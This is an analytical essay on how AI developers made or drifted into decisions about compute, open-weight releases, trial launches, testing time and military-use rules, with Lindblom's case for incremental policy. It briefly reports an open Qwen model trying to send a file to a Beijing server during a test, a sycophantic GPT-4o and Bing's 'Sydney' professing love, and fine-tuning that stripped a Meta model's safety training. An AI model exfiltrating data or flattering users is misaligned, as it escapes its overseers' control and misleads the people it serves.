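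### How the course can still bend

The contracts commit these companies to enormous computing capacity but leave them fairly free to choose how to use it. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that Kaplan and colleagues had put too much weight on model size. With ten times the compute, a developer should make both the model and its training data about 3.2 times as large. DeepMind's next model, Chinchilla, had a quarter of the parameters of its predecessor, used about the same compute and performed better. Developers could follow this advice without giving up any data centers, because the same chips train large and small models.

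A bigger change came in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI reported that o1 improved with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think about each question. Longer thinking uses more compute during *inference*, when the finished model is answering users. Developers began to move compute away from the initial training on text, the stage the 2020 formula describes. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 had used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but expected the next generation to use more again.

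Companies can also pause or renegotiate. OpenAI paused frontier training twice in 2026 despite its promises to buy computing power. Even Nadella's one-way door has partly reopened, since Microsoft and OpenAI amended their agreement in 2026 to let OpenAI sell its products through any cloud provider.

So far, none of this has made the industry spend less. Longer reasoning uses more chips for every answer, and a company that no longer needs a data centre for one purpose can usually find another use for it. Of the four companies whose plans Fitzgerald tracks, only Microsoft lowered its forecast for 2026 in October. It cut $5 billion because its suppliers delivered capacity late.

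## Openness: how leaks, licences and rivals shaped release policy

A company can't take back a model once strangers have copies of the weights, whereas it can renegotiate a contract for servers or find another tenant for a data centre it no longer needs.

### From hosted access to open weights

In 2023 Irene Solaiman, who had worked on model releases at OpenAI before moving to Hugging Face, described a range of release options, from keeping a model entirely private to publishing everything about it. In practice, the options differ mainly in how much the developer can still change after release.

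| Form of access | What outsiders get | What the developer can do later |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted app, such as ChatGPT | Replies | Change the model, ban a user or switch it off |
| Hosted interface for programmers (an API) | Replies inside their own software | The same, though customers' products may break |
| Weights for approved researchers | A copy, with conditions | Refuse new applicants, and sue people who break the terms |
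| Open weights | A copy, usually under a licence | Set different terms for the next model, and sue |
| Open weights, code and training data | Enough to study the model fully, and perhaps rebuild it | Very little |

OpenAI could replace the sycophantic GPT-4o in about a day because every user was talking to the company's own copy. Masnick (2026) mentions in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that Anthropic's Fable 5 went offline for a while in the summer of 2026 after the US government became alarmed about it. A developer can't replace a model or take it offline in this way once people run it on their own machines.

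Suppose 1,000 people download a model and the developer later asks them all to delete it. If each has a 99 per cent chance of complying, the chance that every copy disappears is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, and anyone who keeps a copy can upload it again. Users can also remove the safeguards. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues undid most of the safety training in a 70-billion-parameter Meta model with less than $200 of computing.

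Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, so a developer that expects to learn more about the risks soon has a reason to wait, even if the benefits of release seem to slightly outweigh the risks today. But while it waits, researchers and small firms go without the model and may build on a rival's instead. A developer that has published weights can still change its policy by withholding its next model, as Meta has done.

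### OpenAI, from 2015 to 2025

When OpenAI launched as a non-profit in December 2015, it said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. Its founding statement, quoted in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015), also said that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The word "safely" left room for OpenAI to withhold something, but OpenAI didn't specify what it might withhold.

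Three weeks later, on 2 January 2016, Ilya Sutskever wrote privately to his fellow founders Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman about an article on AI that improves very suddenly. He reasoned that if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware to build the unsafe kind. He therefore thought OpenAI should become "less open" as it got closer to its goal, and that it was fine not to share the science as long as everyone benefited from the result. He still thought sharing everything was right in the short and possibly the medium term "for recruitment purposes" (UPI, 2024). Musk answered the email with "Yup".

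OpenAI published this exchange in March 2024 to answer a lawsuit in which Musk called the company a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft (Fortune, 2024). The emails show that almost from the start, some founders expected OpenAI to become less open. A researcher who joined in 2016 because OpenAI published its work would not have learned this from the founding statement.

In its charter of April 2018, OpenAI first said clearly in public that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing. In February 2019 it withheld the largest version of GPT-2, explaining publicly that people might use it to mass-produce misleading text. It called this an experiment and promised to discuss the strategy again in six months. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, by which time two graduate students at Brown University had published their own replica.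 OpenAI said it had found no strong evidence of misuse.

OpenAI's release policy changed lastingly with GPT-3, which it offered only through an API when it launched the service in June 2020. OpenAI explained that the revenue would pay for research, that few organisations could run so large a model, and that it could cut off anyone who misused the model. These were reasonable arguments about one product, but OpenAI came to rely on selling access to pay for its compute. Publishing its best model would then have meant giving away what its customers were paying for.

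When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it also stopped publishing the model's size, training data and methods, citing both the "competitive landscape" and safety. Sutskever told The Verge at the time that competition was the more pressing reason, and that the company's earlier openness had been a mistake.

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first language models with open weights since GPT-2, in two sizes and under a permissive licence. Altman had written in January that the company was "on the wrong side of history" about open source, and that not all his colleagues agreed. Before the release, OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and judged that even this version did not reach its "High" threshold. This was a sensible test because anyone can retrain open weights. The company's strongest models remained available only through its own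 services.

Judged by the four questions, OpenAI's move away from openness was only partly decided. People with authority discussed the general direction in 2016 and knew that the alternative was to publish everything. But they didn't settle how far or how soon to move in that exchange, which was an email and a one-word reply, and each later choice set the release terms for a single model.

### The LLaMA leak

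Meta took a different route, partly by accident. In February 2023 it announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters. The licence allowed only non-commercial research, and Meta approved applicants case by case. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta had some copies taken down and went on approving researchers, but people could now find LLaMA without its approval.

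Meta chose to send copies of LLaMA to many outsiders, which made a leak fairly likely, so it bears some responsibility. But nobody with the authority to make the model public decided to do so. Someone else posted a link, and the release could not be reversed.

On 18 July Meta released Llama 2, LLaMA's successor, which anyone could download and use commercially for free. Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission, but this affected only a few of Meta's largest rivals.

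The timing suggests that the leak may have caused the change. Within about a week of the leak, a programmer had written software that ran LLaMA on a laptop, and a Stanford team had adapted the smallest model to follow instructions for less than $600. Meta was getting free improvements from people it had never approved. In late April Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, told investors that Meta would benefit if the industry standardised on its tools. The leak had also shown that a research-only licence couldn't keep the weights private, which weakened the case for having one.

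But Meta had favoured openness long before the leak. It had given away PyTorch, now one of the main software tools for building neural networks, and in 2022 it had published the weights of several language models for researchers. It began training Llama 2 in January 2023, before the leak, although it could have chosen the licence later. In June, two US senators criticised Meta over the leak, and if anything that criticism was a reason to be more careful with the next model.

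The leak probably made Meta more willing to allow commercial use, but it seems unlikely to be why Meta published weights at all. Messages from January and February 2023 about the planned terms for Llama 2 would be much better evidence than the order of events, but Meta hasn't published any.

Meta released Llama 2 deliberately. It held back the 34-billion-parameter model, one of four sizes, because it had not had time to test that model thoroughly, so it was approving at least some sizes separately.

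### Meta closes its models and reopens some

In July 2024 Zuckerberg published an essay arguing that open source was necessary for AI to turn out well. He also gave a business reason, quoted in TechRadar's *Mark Zuckerberg claims open-source is 'necessary for a positive AI future'*: Meta didn't want to be locked into a competitor's closed system that could restrict what it built. Meta's business wasn't selling access to models, so it had less to lose than OpenAI did from publishing them.

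A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced, because superintelligence would bring new risks. Fortune (2025) contrasted this with the 2024 essay, but Zuckerberg had already expressed a similar reservation in April 2024. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel then that Meta had not committed to releasing everything, and would stop if a model's abilities changed in a way that made release irresponsible.

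In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark without open weights, a sharp break for its main language models. The Decoder called it Meta's first AI model without open weights, although Meta had withheld a speech generator in 2023. At first Meta offered the API only to selected partners, which in Fortune's (2026) view made the model even more proprietary than rivals' paid models. Zuckerberg said at the launch that the Muse family would include new open models.

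Meta released the first of them, Muse Glimmer, on 10 August under a permissive licence. The model was small enough to run on a personal computer. Zuckerberg published another long essay the same day. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that he warned against leaving advanced AI in the hands of a few companies or governments, and promised that Meta's independent board would approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each release met them.

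Two releases in October show how the new policy works. On the 12th, Meta launched its most capable models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, only through its own services. On the 15th, it published the weights of an older and weaker model as Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion parameters. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that the model received extra safety training because it was going to be public, and that it met the thresholds in the company's safety framework. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, estimates that the extra training lowered the model's score on a widely used index of capabilities by about one point. If Muse Spark Open is as easy to retrain as Llama 2 was, this training may do little to stop a determined user.

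The licence requires products built on the model to display "Built with Muse", companies that make more than $20 million a month to negotiate separate terms, and users to accept a list of forbidden uses. Similar conditions apply to the model's outputs and to modified versions. Lambert expects many developers to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only the worst violations. If so, the terms can help Meta claim a share of large companies' revenue, but they will do little to restrain anyone who wants to do harm.

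Zuckerberg publicly took responsibility for the main changes and considered both open and closed release, so the individual choices count as deliberate decisions. It is less clear that he decided on openness as a general policy, because he always kept the right to judge each model separately. Openness also never became a commitment in the sense of being hard to abandon. Meta dropped it in April and partly resumed it in August, though the Llama models it had already published stayed public throughout.

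### Chinese open-weight models

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a reasoning model that performed nearly as well as OpenAI's o1. The licence let anyone use it commercially. A week later Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day. Altman made his "wrong side of history" remark the same week.

Alibaba, with its Qwen models, and Moonshot, with Kimi, also published many of their models. According to Masnick, they did so because open weights attract developers who would otherwise use American services, and because a model many people build on can become the infrastructure for the next generation of software. The strategy seems to have worked at least partly. Lambert wrote in October 2026 that without Muse Spark Open and one other new American model, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better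 than the best Western one. But he finds that people adopt Western open models far more than Chinese ones of similar size and quality.

Chinese competition gave American companies a reason to publish their models, and Mark Zuckerberg has used that argument. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. 'restrictions'*, reports his complaint that American restrictions benefit foreign labs. Chinese competition also strengthened the argument that publishing a model adds little risk, because similar models were already free to download.

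However, Chinese companies don't publish the weights of every model. On 16 November 2026 Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max only through its own services. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) contrasts it with earlier Qwen flagships, but Qwen3.8-Max was the only earlier model in the top "Max" tier with open weights. Alibaba published those weights on 13 August, the first open release of a Max model according to Internet Info Agency's *Alibaba Cloud Open-Sources Qwen3.8-2.4T Model Weights* (2026). In April it had offered a preview of Qwen3.6-Max only as a hosted service while publishing smaller models. So Qwen4-Max could equally be a return to Alibaba's usual practice after one exception.

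Alibaba's reasons for withholding Max's weights are unclear. A Korean summary of the announcement, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), notes that the announcement promises open weights for smaller Qwen4 models but doesn't mention them for Max. Alibaba said it had removed training data meant to improve the model's attack skills, but it did not connect this with withholding the weights. It can still publish them, as it did with Qwen3.8-Max ten days after launch.

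OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba have therefore adopted much the same policy of selling access to their best models and publishing smaller or older ones. There is no sign that they agreed on this policy, and it resembles what Mintzberg and Waters called a consensus strategy. Lambert ranks Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 above Meta's Muse Spark Open.

### The open letter of July 2026

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, prompted talk in Washington of restricting Chinese models. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, also threatened sanctions over *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. On 24 July Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026), a letter urging policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". OpenAI and Google signed within days. By 2 August the letter had 235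 signatories, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

The signatories argue that open weights lower costs, encourage competition and keep customers from depending on one supplier. They also think openness can make AI safer, because many outsiders can look for flaws and because defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They acknowledge that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace.

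Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Anthropic was the only leading American developer not to sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights, and that open models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He wrote that banning American companies from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wanted tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

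He mainly disagreed with the claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He feared the opposite in biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while making and distributing a vaccine takes years even when it goes well. He thought such questions called for tests before release.

Critics suspected a commercial motive. Bill Gurley, a venture capitalist, said that open weights compete with Anthropic's business strategy, and Masnick argued that the measures Amodei supported would remove much of what makes open models good. Anthropic sells access to closed models, but Nvidia sells chips to people who run open ones, and OpenAI and Google could sign the letter without releasing anything because its demands apply only to policymakers.

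Amodei has the better argument on timing. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That suits a hosted model, which its developer can fix or withdraw once the harm appears, but with open weights the demonstration may come too late. This doesn't show that any model now available is too dangerous to publish, and the tests he proposes could find that most are safe. The signatories are right, though, that outsiders find problems. In October Cohere, a rival developer, reported that an open Qwen model had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a test, but finding the problem didn't remove the copies people had already downloaded.

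### What governments decided

In October 2023, an executive order asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president, to study open weights. The agency reported in July 2024 that there was too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew. The agency had chosen among alternatives, but it could only advise, and it left the larger question of whether to restrict open weights for later.

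In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule controlling exports of the weights of very large closed models. The rule exempted all open weights, as well as any closed model less capable than the best open one, so each new open model that beat the previous best would have narrowed the controls. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May, before companies had to comply, and declared its support for open-weight models in July.

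Each company decides for itself how open its frontier models should be, and one company's decision to publish can make another's restraint nearly pointless. The industry's present mix of open and closed models results from these separate decisions, and no government or other body with authority over both American and Chinese developers has chosen how open the models should be.

The European Union has gone furthest in making binding rules. Its AI Act excuses open-source models from some paperwork unless they are powerful enough to pose a "systemic risk". Developers of models that powerful must assess and reduce the dangers whether the weights are open or closed. Since August 2026 the European Commission has also had the power to make a developer withdraw or recall a model. A company that had published the weights could comply by closing its download page, but anyone who already had a copy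 could keep using it.

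## Trial releases and policy edits that became lasting practice

A company can withdraw a hosted model, so it may launch a product as a trial and expect to end the trial if it goes badly. Developers call such launches "research previews", "betas" or "experimental" releases. ChatGPT began as a research preview, and within about two months it was too popular and valuable for OpenAI to take down.

### What the label does

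Many internal rules apply only to a "release" or a "launch", so staff who call something a test may not have to follow them. Calling it a test also suggests to whoever approves it that few people will use the product and that the company can easily remove it. An approver who believes both has good reason to ask fewer questions.

OpenAI calls its approach "iterative deployment", which means releasing AI systems in steps and learning from how people use them. In March 2025 Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, criticised the company's latest statement of this approach because he thought it inclined OpenAI to release models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). A trial is supposed to provide such evidence, so nobody has it when the trial starts.

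Withdrawing a trial release gets more expensive while the evidence about it comes in, which is an example of Collingridge's dilemma. Suppose a free chatbot has a fault that its maker can't fix, and the fault does $5 of harm a year to the average user. In the first week, this user has only played with the chatbot, so losing it would cost her $1, and the company should take it down. A year later, she keeps her notes in it and her employer has built a help desk on it, so losing it would cost her $20. Withdrawing the chatbot would now hurt her more than leaving it up, even though the fault is as harmful as before. Keeping it may be the right choice by then, but nobody approved a product that people would depend on. The company also has a financial reason to keep it up, because withdrawal would lose revenue and other people bear most of the harm.

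### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Sam Altman called it "an early demo" and "very much a research release" in his announcement, which Willison (2025) reproduces.

OpenAI nearly didn't launch ChatGPT. Greg Brockman told Forbes a few months later, "None of us were that enamored by it." According to Forbes, Altman and his colleagues decided that autumn to shelve the chatbot and work on tools for particular fields, then changed their minds in November because those tools hadn't caught on inside the company. Briefly's *OpenAI launched ChatGPT and doubled in size. The result was pure chaos* adds that rumours of a chatbot from Anthropic made them move faster. Briefly only summarises another article, but the rumours had some basis, since Anthropic had built a chatbot and was holding it back.

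OpenAI employees ran a betting pool on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT reached a million users in five days. The report that Willison (2023) quotes also says that many staff who weren't directly involved, including some in safety roles, didn't notice the launch. "Low-key research preview" became a company joke that employees printed on laptop stickers.

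OpenAI staff's low expectations for ChatGPT were reasonable. Programmers had been using similar models through the company's API for almost a year without attracting much attention. ChatGPT was better at conversation, but the main novelty was a free web page where anyone could use it. Staff seem to have judged the launch by what the model could do, which had changed little, and overlooked how many more people could now use it.

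Helen Toner, who in 2022 was a director of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI, said on a podcast in 2024 that the board had no advance notice of ChatGPT's release. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," she said, according to the South China Morning Post. She repeated this under oath in a video deposition shown to jurors in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. The Daily Journal reports that she said she was used to the board not being informed about things. Shivon Zilis, another director in 2022, said the board had voiced "extreme concern" that the release went ahead without the board being told, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*.

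Toner voted to remove Altman in 2023, and Zilis has children with Musk, so neither is a neutral witness. But OpenAI's reply to Toner in 2024 didn't deny what she said about ChatGPT. In Engadget's *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter*, Bret Taylor, who now chairs the board, said the company was disappointed that she kept revisiting these issues. He cited an independent review's finding that the old board didn't fire Altman over product safety or the pace of development. That finding doesn't address what the board knew a year earlier.

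Toner's account of "the board" makes most sense as a claim about the directors who didn't work at OpenAI, because Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever were also directors. Microsoft had a few weeks' notice of the public test, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Telecomlive summarises, and some of its employees worried that ChatGPT would upstage the new version of its Bing search engine. OpenAI had therefore warned its main investor but not the outside directors whose job was to oversee its chief executive.

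It's debatable whether OpenAI should have asked its board to approve ChatGPT's release. Piedmont Exedra reported that David Schizer, a law professor whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, explained that a nonprofit's board oversees its officers and doesn't manage the organisation itself. Few boards approve demonstrations, and if ChatGPT had drawn only 100,000 curious visitors, hardly anyone would have minded that the directors heard about it late.

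OpenAI's executives had the authority to launch ChatGPT as a demonstration, and they did so after considering whether to shelve it, but they were deciding only on the next step. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January, and on 1 February OpenAI announced a subscription at $20 a month. OpenAI was now committed to running a mass consumer service, which its executives had only partly decided to do.

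### How rivals changed their plans

Google had a comparable chatbot, LaMDA, but had kept it from the public. In December 2022 its managers told staff that a company of its size had more reputation to lose than a start-up and had to move more cautiously. The following month, the New York Times described a presentation to Google executives with proposals to "recalibrate" how much risk the company would accept and to create a "green lane" for faster reviews. Google launched its chatbot Bard in March 2023 and called it an experiment. The AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation in New York, shares a report that ChatGPT "probably pushed others to deployment".

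Anthropic held back its chatbot, Claude, from the summer of 2022, partly because it feared starting a race, and then released it the same month as Bard. Microsoft had already opened a new Bing, built on a version of GPT-4, to a limited group of users in February. OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks, according to Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*, which relies on the Wall Street Journal. Bing soon told a New York Times columnist that its name was Sydney and that it was in love with him, and Microsoft limited conversations to five exchanges.

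OpenAI's staff expected little from ChatGPT, which they released as a demonstration, but it changed how much risk Google was willing to take. Google and Microsoft made deliberate decisions in response, but the people who approved ChatGPT's release had not considered what rivals would do if it succeeded.

### The Bing test in India

Microsoft had already tried a Bing chatbot with the same name, Sydney, on the public. A user in India reported disturbing replies from it on 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT appeared, according to Fortune (2023).

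A review process for such cases already existed. Microsoft says that it and OpenAI set up the processes for a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. The board was to review all models above certain capability thresholds "in advance of their first release or downstream deployment", and both companies used it for GPT-4.

Microsoft's account of its testing in India changed. In February 2023 it told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature there in late 2020, "based on earlier models", which may have been accurate but didn't mention GPT-4. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, complained publicly that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* covered his complaint and Microsoft's denial. Microsoft later confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to Madhyamam,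 an Indian news outlet summarising a New Yorker investigation.

Madhyamam also reports that OpenAI had advised against the test, but that nobody told OpenAI's leaders about it at the time. Both can be true only if the advice came from less senior staff or was about a plan that leaders didn't know had gone ahead. Tasha McCauley, a director, heard about the test informally after a board meeting at which Altman hadn't mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, said it had been "kind of completely ignored".

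Whoever approved the test at Microsoft could have waited for the review. If that person knew about the rule, they chose to bypass it, and "drift" is too mild a word for that. They may instead have thought that a trial in one country didn't count as a release, in which case calling it a trial led them to skip the review. Microsoft hasn't said who approved the test, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

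A similar dispute arose inside OpenAI. Mira Murati, its former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. She said she did not believe he was telling the truth, as reported by Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*. Musk's lawyers said that OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. A review board offers little protection if an executive can exempt a model by saying that someone else has approved the exemption.

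### GPT-4o's removal and return

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, and on 7 August it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users objected so strongly that the company reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026). OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" if the company ever retired it.

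OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had needed more time to switch models for work such as generating creative ideas. Others preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes that some people had become attached to it. OpenAI used this feedback to change the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and added controls for warmth and enthusiasm.

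OpenAI announced GPT-4o's final removal on 29 January 2026, with 15 days' notice, and said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. This is a rare published measurement of how many people still depended on an old model, but the percentage can make that group look smaller than it was. OpenAI had reported 800 million weekly users the previous October, and 0.1 per cent of that would be 800,000 people, or fewer if the percentage refers to daily users. Free users couldn't choose GPT-4o, so if 5 per cent of users were paying, 0.1 per cent of all users would be 2 per cent of those who could.

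The figure also doesn't measure how much any of them minded. It counts a novelist halfway through a book, someone who treated the model as a friend, and a user who never got round to changing a setting equally. There is no matching figure from August 2025, so the decline since GPT-4o's return is unknown.

OpenAI had trained GPT-4o partly on users' ratings, so it wanted people to like the model. There is no evidence that anyone there decided to make them depend on it, and the company's hasty reversal of the model's removal suggests that it hadn't expected them to. The dependence therefore counts as undecided, although OpenAI removed, restored and retired the model deliberately. Users' dependence created a commitment, but OpenAI could end it after six months and some work on the replacements.

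Retiring models has since become routine. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, about four months after its launch, according to the company's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* says organisations can turn on some older models for a limited transition period. When models are retired sooner, people have less time to build habits around any one of them, though they may depend just as much on ChatGPT as a whole.

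### Less time for testing

A launch date can also determine how long testers have. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to evaluate its newest models, down from months previously. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but some had less than a week with o3. One person who tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

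OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automated tests run faster, but they may not cover a danger that took people two months to notice. METR, which tested o3 before its release, also wrote that it had done the testing in a relatively short time.

OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4, and critics later used that as a baseline, though it had never been a rule. Someone chose each later launch date, but OpenAI hasn't said whether anyone with authority considered how much testing frontier models should get in general. Judging by the public evidence, shortening the testing period was at most partly a deliberate decision.

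Safety documents were also late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 but didn't publish a *model card*, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, until 16 April. Before then, a Google manager said that the release was "experimental" and that the company would publish the card when the model became generally available. But within a week of launch, anyone could use the model free in the Gemini app. OpenAI launched its research agent, Deep Research, on 2 February and published the safety report on 25 February. In April it released GPT-4.1 without a separate report because, it said, the model wasn't at the frontier.

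Both companies said they had tested these models before release, and publishing a document late doesn't prove otherwise. But outsiders can't question the tests until they can read about them, and by then people are already using the models.

Since January 2026, a California law has required developers to publish a report by the day they deploy a new frontier model. The law sets no minimum testing period, and it exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model. The exemption is sensible because outside testers need early access, but a company might try to stretch it to cover a public "preview".

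### Edits to the rules on military use

Companies can change a lasting practice by editing a web page. OpenAI's usage policies listed "military and warfare" among the banned uses with a high risk of physical harm until 10 January 2024, when the company published a shorter version without that phrase. The new version still told users not to develop or use weapons.

In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that broke international norms. It removed both promises on 4 February 2025.

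Anthropic faced the opposite situation when the Pentagon, which was already using Claude, wanted it to drop restrictions it meant to keep. The Pentagon sought the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February 2026 to agree, and Dario Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

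| | What the company announced | How outsiders learned what had changed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024 | A rewrite to make its policies clearer and "more readable" | The Intercept noticed the missing words and reported them two days later |
| Google, February 2025 | New AI principles, in a post by two named executives | Reporters compared the new principles with the old ones |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | A refusal, in a statement under its chief executive's name | From the statement itself, and from the Pentagon's public demands |

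OpenAI gave a fuller explanation when journalists asked. It said some national security work fitted its mission, such as building cybersecurity tools with a Pentagon research agency, and the old wording had seemed to rule this out. That is a reasonable case for a narrower ban, and it suggests the deletion was more than a matter of style. OpenAI agreed to work with the defence company Anduril on countering drones in December 2024, and won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million the following June. OpenAI decided to make the deletion, but it isn't known whether anyone had this later work in mind at the time, so its wider move into military work counts as partly decided.

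In a post, Google's executives wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments sharing their values should work together on national security. The removal of Google's old pledge against weapons counts as a decision, because the executives had the authority to make it and keeping the pledge was an obvious alternative. But someone who read only the post could easily have missed that the ban on weapons was gone.

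Anthropic's refusal passes all four questions. Amodei had the authority to decide and a specific alternative, and he knew the possible consequences of refusing. He argued that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and that the law didn't yet adequately address AI's ability to assemble scattered personal data into a picture of someone's life. Pentagon officials replied that they didn't want to use AI for either purpose, and that a supplier shouldn't dictate how the military operates within the law. They had a point about accountability, since voters can't remove the head of Anthropic as they can a government.

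President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products on the day of the deadline, and Hegseth moved to label the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the deadline. Altman soon admitted the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added explicit language against domestic surveillance.

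Anthropic had been more flexible in June 2024, when it announced exceptions that let selected government agencies use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence. Its refusal in 2026 was so visible largely because the Pentagon had asked in writing and set a deadline. OpenAI in 2024 and Google in 2025 could choose the timing and wording of their changes, and they didn't need anyone outside to agree before they removed their old promises.

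## The case for deciding in small steps

Charles Lindblom, an economist at Yale, published the best-known defence of small steps, "The Science of 'Muddling Through'", in 1959. He thought that nobody could settle complicated matters by considering each one as a whole, with all the alternatives laid out. His argument applies to a company that tries to avoid drift by taking every important question to its board in that form.

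### Muddling through

Lindblom compared two methods of making policy. Under the "root" method, officials first agree on what they value, then list every policy that might achieve it, predict the effects of each and pick the best. Under the "branch" method, or successive limited comparisons, they start from the existing policy and compare a few options that differ slightly from it. They work out their values and policies together, according to Lindblom's comparison as reproduced in the University of Utah's *Muddling Through*.

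Lindblom (1961), in *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures*, gave two main reasons why the root method fails. The first is that people can't absorb enough information. The US federal budget ran to 2,000 pages, and committee hearings added many thousands more. No person or committee could make all the comparisons that a full review required. Dividing up the work helps, but someone still has to fit the parts together.

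The second reason is that people disagree about objectives. One legislator wants lower taxes for their own sake, and another wants them as a way to reach full employment. Both can vote for the same tax cut even if they never agree on what it is for. Many people also don't know their own priorities until they face a real choice. They can't say in the abstract how much inflation they would accept for lower unemployment, but they can choose between two particular policies.

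Acquisition Talk's *DoD should control R&D programs incrementally, not through lifecycle controls predicted up-front* (2020) applies the 1959 article to American weapons programmes and quotes its four reasons why small changes avoid lasting mistakes. First, past steps show officials what a similar step is likely to do. Second, officials don't have to predict the distant future, because no step has to solve the whole problem. Third, each step lets them test their earlier predictions. Fourth, they can often correct an error sooner than if they made large changes far apart.

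Officials who decide in small steps deliberately ignore many consequences, and Lindblom relied on other people to deal with them. In his example, a president plans new highways for the sake of defence, traffic and economic growth. Toll-road owners and state governments object, and Congress changes the plan. Years later, churches notice that people go driving on Sundays and look for ways to win them back. Lindblom called this process partisan mutual adjustment. People may react to what others have done, avoid interfering in one another's areas, or bargain and apply pressure.

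This can work better than a central plan because nobody has to collect all the facts or get everyone to agree on values. Lindblom thought it might even be best for the total military budget to emerge from separate choices about particular programmes. "A policy is not always a decision," he wrote. Such a total would count as undecided, or at most partly decided, by the four questions, and Lindblom would see no harm in that.

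Abram Bergson, a Harvard economist, replied in a comment published with the 1961 paper that even a modest government action can affect prices and incomes widely, so officials need some general principles to judge it. In 1964 the Israeli political scientist Yehezkel Dror added that small steps are suitable only when existing policy is broadly satisfactory and both the problem and the means of dealing with it stay much the same. AI developers can rarely count on that last condition, since their models change every few months.

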